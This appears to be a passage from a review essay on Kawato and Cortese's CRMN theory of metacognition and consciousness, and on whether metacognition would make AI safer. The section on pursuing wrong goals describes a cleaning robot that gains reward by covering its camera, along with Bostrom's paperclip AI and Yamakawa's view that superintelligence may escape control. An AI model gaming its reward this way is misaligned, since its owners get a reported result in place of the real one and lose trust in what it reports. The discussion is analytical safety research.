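This shows that the CRMN is unusually specific, and therefore easier to test, but not that it is true. The comparison also favours a theory that began as a computer model of learning, while some of its rivals set out to explain what experience is. Cortese and Kawato accept that integrated information theory would be "transformative" if valid, but point to serious doubts about its axioms.

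The CRMN is closest to a version of higher-order theory that Hakwan Lau and Samuel Gershman developed independently. They compared the prefrontal cortex to part of a generative adversarial network, an AI system in which two networks compete. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, likens one network to a forger and the other to a connoisseur who tries to spot the fakes. In the brain, the connoisseur would judge whether activity came from the outside world or from imagination. Kawato and Cortese object that a connoisseur has to learn from examples already labelled real or fake, and nobody labels them in the brain. They instead propose using the mismatches and reward prediction errors, which the brain can calculate for itself.

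One objection to the CRMN is that people immediately notice surprising sounds, such as a loud bang, even though the large prediction error should lower responsibility and keep the sound out of consciousness. Cortese and Kawato reply that the brain may focus on the modules with large errors and quickly correct them, after which the sound becomes conscious. This is plausible, but it needs an extra mechanism, because the formulas direct learning away from pairs with large errors.

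Another objection is that the theory may not explain experience at all. Cortese and Kawato say it gives a mathematical definition of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. But the three-pair example above has low entropy, and nobody would think a few lines of arithmetic feel anything. Cortese and Kawato could answer that consciousness also requires layers, modules, compressed information and an agent acting in a changing world. But a robot could meet all these conditions, and the theory gives no independent reason to think the robot would feel anything either.

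They do suggest a function for consciousness, which is to compress many streams of information into a simple sequence of snapshots that the brain can use to act now, replay the past and imagine the future. They add that reinforcement learning should need consciousness only when a problem is vast and involves many senses and levels. This seems to conflict with the 2021 paper, which calls the gambling task "gigantic" even though participants learned it unconsciously. Both claims can be true only if the task was large in some other way.

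The theory makes testable predictions. Cortese and Kawato expect people to judge their confidence in several features of a scene as quickly and accurately as in one, because metacognition can run in parallel. Consciousness should have only one unified content at a time, and here they cite binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and people usually experience the two in alternation. They also predict that the prefrontal cortex is critical for consciousness, which supporters of recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory dispute.

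### Attempts to build and test it

Kawato and Cortese want engineers to build the model pairs and the responsibility network out of deep neural networks. They write that this could begin a new generation of AI with metacognition, consciousness and the ability to learn from few examples. Such a system would also keep updating models it did not currently need. This could help in the real world, where useful data are scarce and a skill that is irrelevant now may soon matter.

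The CRMN is a kind of mixture of experts, a design from 1991 in which a gating network divides work among specialised networks, and which many large language models now use. Their gates usually choose experts from the input alone, whereas the CRMN's would also check whether each expert's two models agreed and how well that expert predicted reward. The success of these language models shows that gating is practical, but it is not evidence that the CRMN's method works or produces metacognition.

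In 2021, Kawato and Cortese planned to start by using a simplified CRMN to model how volunteers had learned abstract rules in an earlier experiment. In 2024, they still described simulations as future work and listed three obstacles to measuring the theory's variables in a brain. Researchers mostly cannot observe the model pairs directly, do not know where one module ends and the next begins, and have no good mathematical description of how the brain moves from raw to abstract information.

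Kawato and Cortese propose simulating the network on a task, calculating its responsibility signals and entropy for each trial, and looking for matching patterns in brain scans. They would then use neurofeedback to raise or lower the entropy in people's prefrontal cortex and see whether those people more often reported seeing things that were not there. An earlier experiment by J. D. Knotts and colleagues reinforced brain patterns for high confidence and the colour red together, and linked such patterns to more false reports. Kawato and Cortese concluded from it that producing a conscious experience this way was probably too difficult without an explicit model like theirs.

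There is no sign that anyone has built or tested the full CRMN. ATR's *Mitsuo Kawato Publication List*, revised in November 2025, includes the 2021 and 2024 papers but no title that describes a working version. ATR's *Publications* (2010), a list of his colleagues' work last updated in March 2026, has no such title either. A paper on another subject could still contain a simulation that its title doesn't mention, or a different group could have published one that neither list covers.

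Work on some parts of the network has gone further. Kawato, Cortese and two colleagues are developing a computer model of learning in two modules of the cerebellum, according to a KAKEN record. In preliminary results, the model reproduced the activity of the error-carrying nerve fibres and the licking of mice that had learned when to respond to a cue. The researchers plan to expand it into a large network of simulated cerebellar neurons. The record does not mention a simulation of the prefrontal network that would compare the modules.

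## Whether metacognition would make AI safer

Kawato does not claim that metacognition would make AI safer. Kawato's 2021 slides present it as an aid to learning. Kawato and Cortese wrote that building their model "may inaugurate new-generation artificial intelligence", but they did not say in that paper or in their 2024 review that such AI would be safer or easier to align.

Other researchers do make this claim. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that today's AI lacks wisdom, largely because its metacognition is poor. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke at the Yokohama forum, is a co-author. One of their examples of wisdom is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. They argue that an AI with well-calibrated confidence, which is right about 80% of the time when it is 80%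 sure, could focus its care on the most likely risks, anticipate its own failures and recognise dangerous moments as they arose.

Kawato's theory could support a similar argument, though he has not made it. The argument would need four premises:

1. A machine with a network like the CRMN can tell when its models are failing.
2. It acts on this knowledge by holding back or asking for help.
3. It reports its doubts accurately, so people know when to step in.
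4. The harmful things it might do are mostly things it has doubts about.

If all four are true, a hospital AI of this kind would pass an unusual case to a doctor instead of guessing.

### Detecting errors

The CRMN's responsibility signals are only relative, so it could miss a failure of all its models at once. Engineers could fix this by also checking the raw errors, before the network turns them into shares, and stopping the machine when every error is large.

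The way the network learns is a harder problem. Kawato and Cortese write that rewards and the minimisation of entropy drive all learning in their architecture. A machine could lower its entropy by finding a better model and concentrating responsibility on it, but it could also do so by letting a mediocre model take responsibility from the rest, which would make the machine more confident but no more accurate.

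Designers could counter this by scoring the machine's confidence against results. If the machine gives a probability p that its answer is right, they can penalise it by (1 − p)² when the answer is right and by p² when it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 0.81 if the machine claimed 90% confidence and 0.25 if it claimed 50%. The average penalty is lowest when p equals the machine's true chance of being right, so exaggerating confidence raises it.

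This ensures good calibration only in situations like those used for training, and the greatest dangers may come in new ones. Cortese and Kawato expect a brain's confidence about different things, such as colour and motion, to be related but distinct. A machine built on their theory might therefore judge itself well in one area and badly in another. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that language models trained to predict their own accuracy do not all develop the same kind of metacognition, so a good score on such predictions does not show how a model makes them.

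### Acting on doubt

There is good evidence that language models can withhold answers when their confidence is low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers first measured how confident models were in their answers, then let them decline to answer. Over 1,000 trials, Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google, tended to abstain only when its confidence was below 38.6%. In a later phase, the researchers told the model how confident it had to be to answer, and it abstained more often as they raised the threshold. They conclude that confidence helps to cause abstention rather than merely accompanying it.

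A threshold of 38.6% may seem reckless, since a well-calibrated model that answers at 40% confidence will be wrong more often than right. Whether it is reckless depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. Answering is better than abstaining when

p > c/(1 + c)

Gemma's threshold would be correct if c were about 0.63, meaning that a wrong answer did about 63% as much harm as a right answer did good. That might be reasonable for a quiz. If the question were about a drug dose, and a wrong answer did 19 times as much harm as a right answer did good, the threshold should be 95%.

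A machine therefore can't use confidence alone to decide when to hold back. It also needs an estimate of how bad its mistakes would be, which depends on what people value. People may be able to set the confidence threshold themselves, as Gemma's response to instructions suggests. This is harder when a machine makes many kinds of decisions and nobody has estimated in advance how bad a mistake in each would be.

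Too much self-doubt can also do harm. *Metacognitive Closure and Consciousness in Large Language Models* (Yoshizawa and Mogi, 2026) describes earlier research in which prompting models to monitor their own thinking improved performance overall but also led to overthinking and to corrections that introduced errors.

### Reporting doubt

People are often poor at explaining their own decisions. One theory, described by Johnson and colleagues, is that this is because people infer their reasons afterwards from what they did, rather than observing them. Language models can make similar mistakes.

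*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares models' descriptions of their own behavior with their actual behavior. In one example, researchers asked two models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Both predicted that it would not, but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622. Current models had some skill at such questions but were far from perfect, and even leading models could fail on simple cases.

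Training improved the models' scores, but experiments on whether the gains transferred between models suggested that they had become better at predicting behaviour, not that they had gained direct access to its causes. A model can make such predictions from general knowledge of how language models behave. This is still useful for everyday errors, but less reassuring if a model behaves in an unusual way that its general knowledge doesn't cover.

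Another approach is to train models to express the right amount of doubt. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The researchers estimate internal confidence by checking how consistent each sentence of an answer is with the model's other answers. Each of those answers scores 0 if it agrees with the sentence, 1 if it disagrees and 0.5 otherwise. On a simple average, seven agreements, one disagreement and two unclear cases would give an inconsistency of 0.2 and an internal confidence of 0.8, so the model should not present the sentence as certain.

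This method can make a model's reports more faithful, but a model that repeats the same mistake every time is consistent, so it would faithfully report high confidence in a wrong answer. For people to rely on a model's reports, its confidence also has to match its accuracy.

The strongest reply to the problem of unreliable reports is that engineers don't have to rely on them. In the gambling experiment, Cortese and colleagues read confidence from brain activity and also asked participants about it. A machine built on the CRMN would calculate its errors and responsibility signals explicitly, so engineers could read them directly. This is probably the theory's most promising feature for safety. Engineers would still need to check that these signals controlled what the machine did.

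### Pursuing the wrong goals

The last premise, that harmful actions are mostly ones the machine has low confidence in, is the weakest. Cortese and Kawato say the CRMN's purpose is to maximise expected reward, and add in a footnote that what counts as reward depends on the objective. Their theory explains how a brain could pursue an objective efficiently, but not how to choose a good one.

A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera sees no dirt could learn to cover the camera. It would correctly predict both the black image and the reward, so its reward prediction error and the mismatch between its models would both be close to zero. The network would then give high responsibility to the models that cover the camera, and the robot would be confident. But neither error measures whether the floor is clean, which is what its owner wanted.

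Better metacognition could even make a misaligned system more dangerous. Johnson and colleagues discuss Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Such a machine would be better at its task if it learned from few examples and knew which of its plans were likely to fail.

A good reply is that a machine could doubt its goals as well as its beliefs. Johnson and colleagues note that goals fixed in advance are likely to be wrong or become outdated, and argue that better metacognition would reduce the risk of misaligned goals. Stuart Russell, another speaker at the Yokohama forum, and his colleagues have worked on a mathematical version of this idea. Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that its owner would value a plan at +10 and a 40% chance that the owner would value it at −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the machine asks first and the owner stops the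 plan if it is bad, the expected value rises to 6. A machine that was certain of the plan's value would gain nothing by asking.

But this machine asks because it already aims to do what its owner values and is unsure what that is. The cleaning robot aims to get its reward and knows how, so it has no reason to ask. Doubt about goals can help a machine that is already trying to serve people, but it can't give a machine that aim.

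The case that metacognition would make AI safer is therefore much stronger for accidents than for misalignment. Johnson and colleagues say the main risk for now is that systems people rely on will fail, giving the examples of a badly made surgical robot and incompetent tax advice. Many such failures come from ignorance or poor judgement, and a machine that recognised its limits could avoid some of them.

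### Reception of Kawato's ideas

Alignment researchers appear to have taken little notice of Kawato's theory. No known work from their field, in Japan or elsewhere, discusses it in detail, and the known citations are brief. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) includes the 2021 paper by Kawato and Cortese among its more than 130 references. Yoshizawa and Mogi, who work in Tokyo, cite the paper once, as an example of research on metacognition in AI.

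Mogi (2026), in *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy*, comes closer to the safety argument. He writes that metacognition "might be necessary" to make AI stable and robust in uses from generative AI to self-driving cars. His main suggestion for alignment, though, is that AI should do the tasks that don't need consciousness while people concentrate on those that do.

One likely reason for the lack of interest is that Kawato has not presented his theory as a way to make AI safe. Another is that there is no working version for safety researchers to test.

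### Brain-based proposals that reached the safety community

Japan's AI safety community has been open to other ideas from brain science. The second TAIS conference was a free one-day event in Tokyo on 12 April 2025. TAIS (2025) lists 169 attendees, but there were only 120 seats, so the figure may include people who registered but did not come. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, led a workshop on securing advanced AI. Ryota Kanai, representing Araya and ALIGN, led the only other workshop, which was the same length and covered the global workspace as a key to AI consciousness.

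Some researchers think a global workspace could help AI with the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out what is relevant without considering everything. The programme doesn't describe Kanai's argument, so it is unclear whether he connected the theory to safety. A workspace would share information within a system, but something else would still have to set the system's goals.

Hiroshi Yamakawa's proposal is explicitly about the dangers of advanced AI. Yamakawa is a director of ALIGN and chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit he co-founded in 2015. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) argues that people may be unable to keep superintelligent AI under control. He thinks alignment research is limited because it assumes such AI will be a tool. He proposes "mutual alignment", in which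 people and superintelligent AI recognise each other's dignity and adjust to each other.

An AI modelled on the human brain would act as a go-between that could explain people to superintelligent systems and those systems to people. It would think much as people do, but at a speed closer to that of a superintelligence. Because researchers could match its calculations to brain activity, they could interpret states such as pain and empathy. Yamakawa calls this brain-based interpretability. The AI could also preserve human culture, argue for human welfare and eventually become a successor to humanity. Yamakawa's group plans to publish a design early, so that whoever builds the first human-level AI can make it more brain-like.

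The proposal depends on how well scientists understand the brain, and their understanding is still limited. In the gambling experiment, the decoder for reward prediction errors did little better than guessing. An artificial brain would be easier to study, because engineers could record every part of it. But even if they could read a human-like mind perfectly, it might be selfish or dishonest, as people sometimes are. Yamakawa's one-page summary does not mention Kawato, though a theory like the CRMN, which assigns each calculation to a part of the brain, could be useful for designing an artificial one.

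Yamakawa has since brought related ideas into ALIGN. In June 2025 he published a manifesto calling for humans and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being, and ALIGN's chapter on the subject developed from that work.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, focuses on where the brain's goals come from. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, his theory divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

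The steering subsystem has to respond to concepts that evolution could not have built into it. For example, a scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague, even though the concept of a colleague has to be learned. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors make this possible. They receive signals from the learning subsystem and learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react, so a learned idea can come to trigger an inborn feeling. If engineers build AI with a similar structure, Byrnes thinks the task for alignment will be to design the steering subsystem so that the AI develops concern for others instead of selfish motives.

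This picture has some biological support. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if much of the brain's evolved detail were for steering. According to the essay, however, the details are far from confirmed, and Byrnes's model may be of little use to AI safety if large language models can reach general intelligence without becoming more like brains. Byrnes doubts that they can, but many AI researchers disagree.

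Nearly all the brain areas in Kawato's theory, including the cerebellum and the prefrontal cortex, belong to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem. If Byrnes is right, the CRMN could help explain how a brain-like AI learns and judges its own models, but not where its motives come from.
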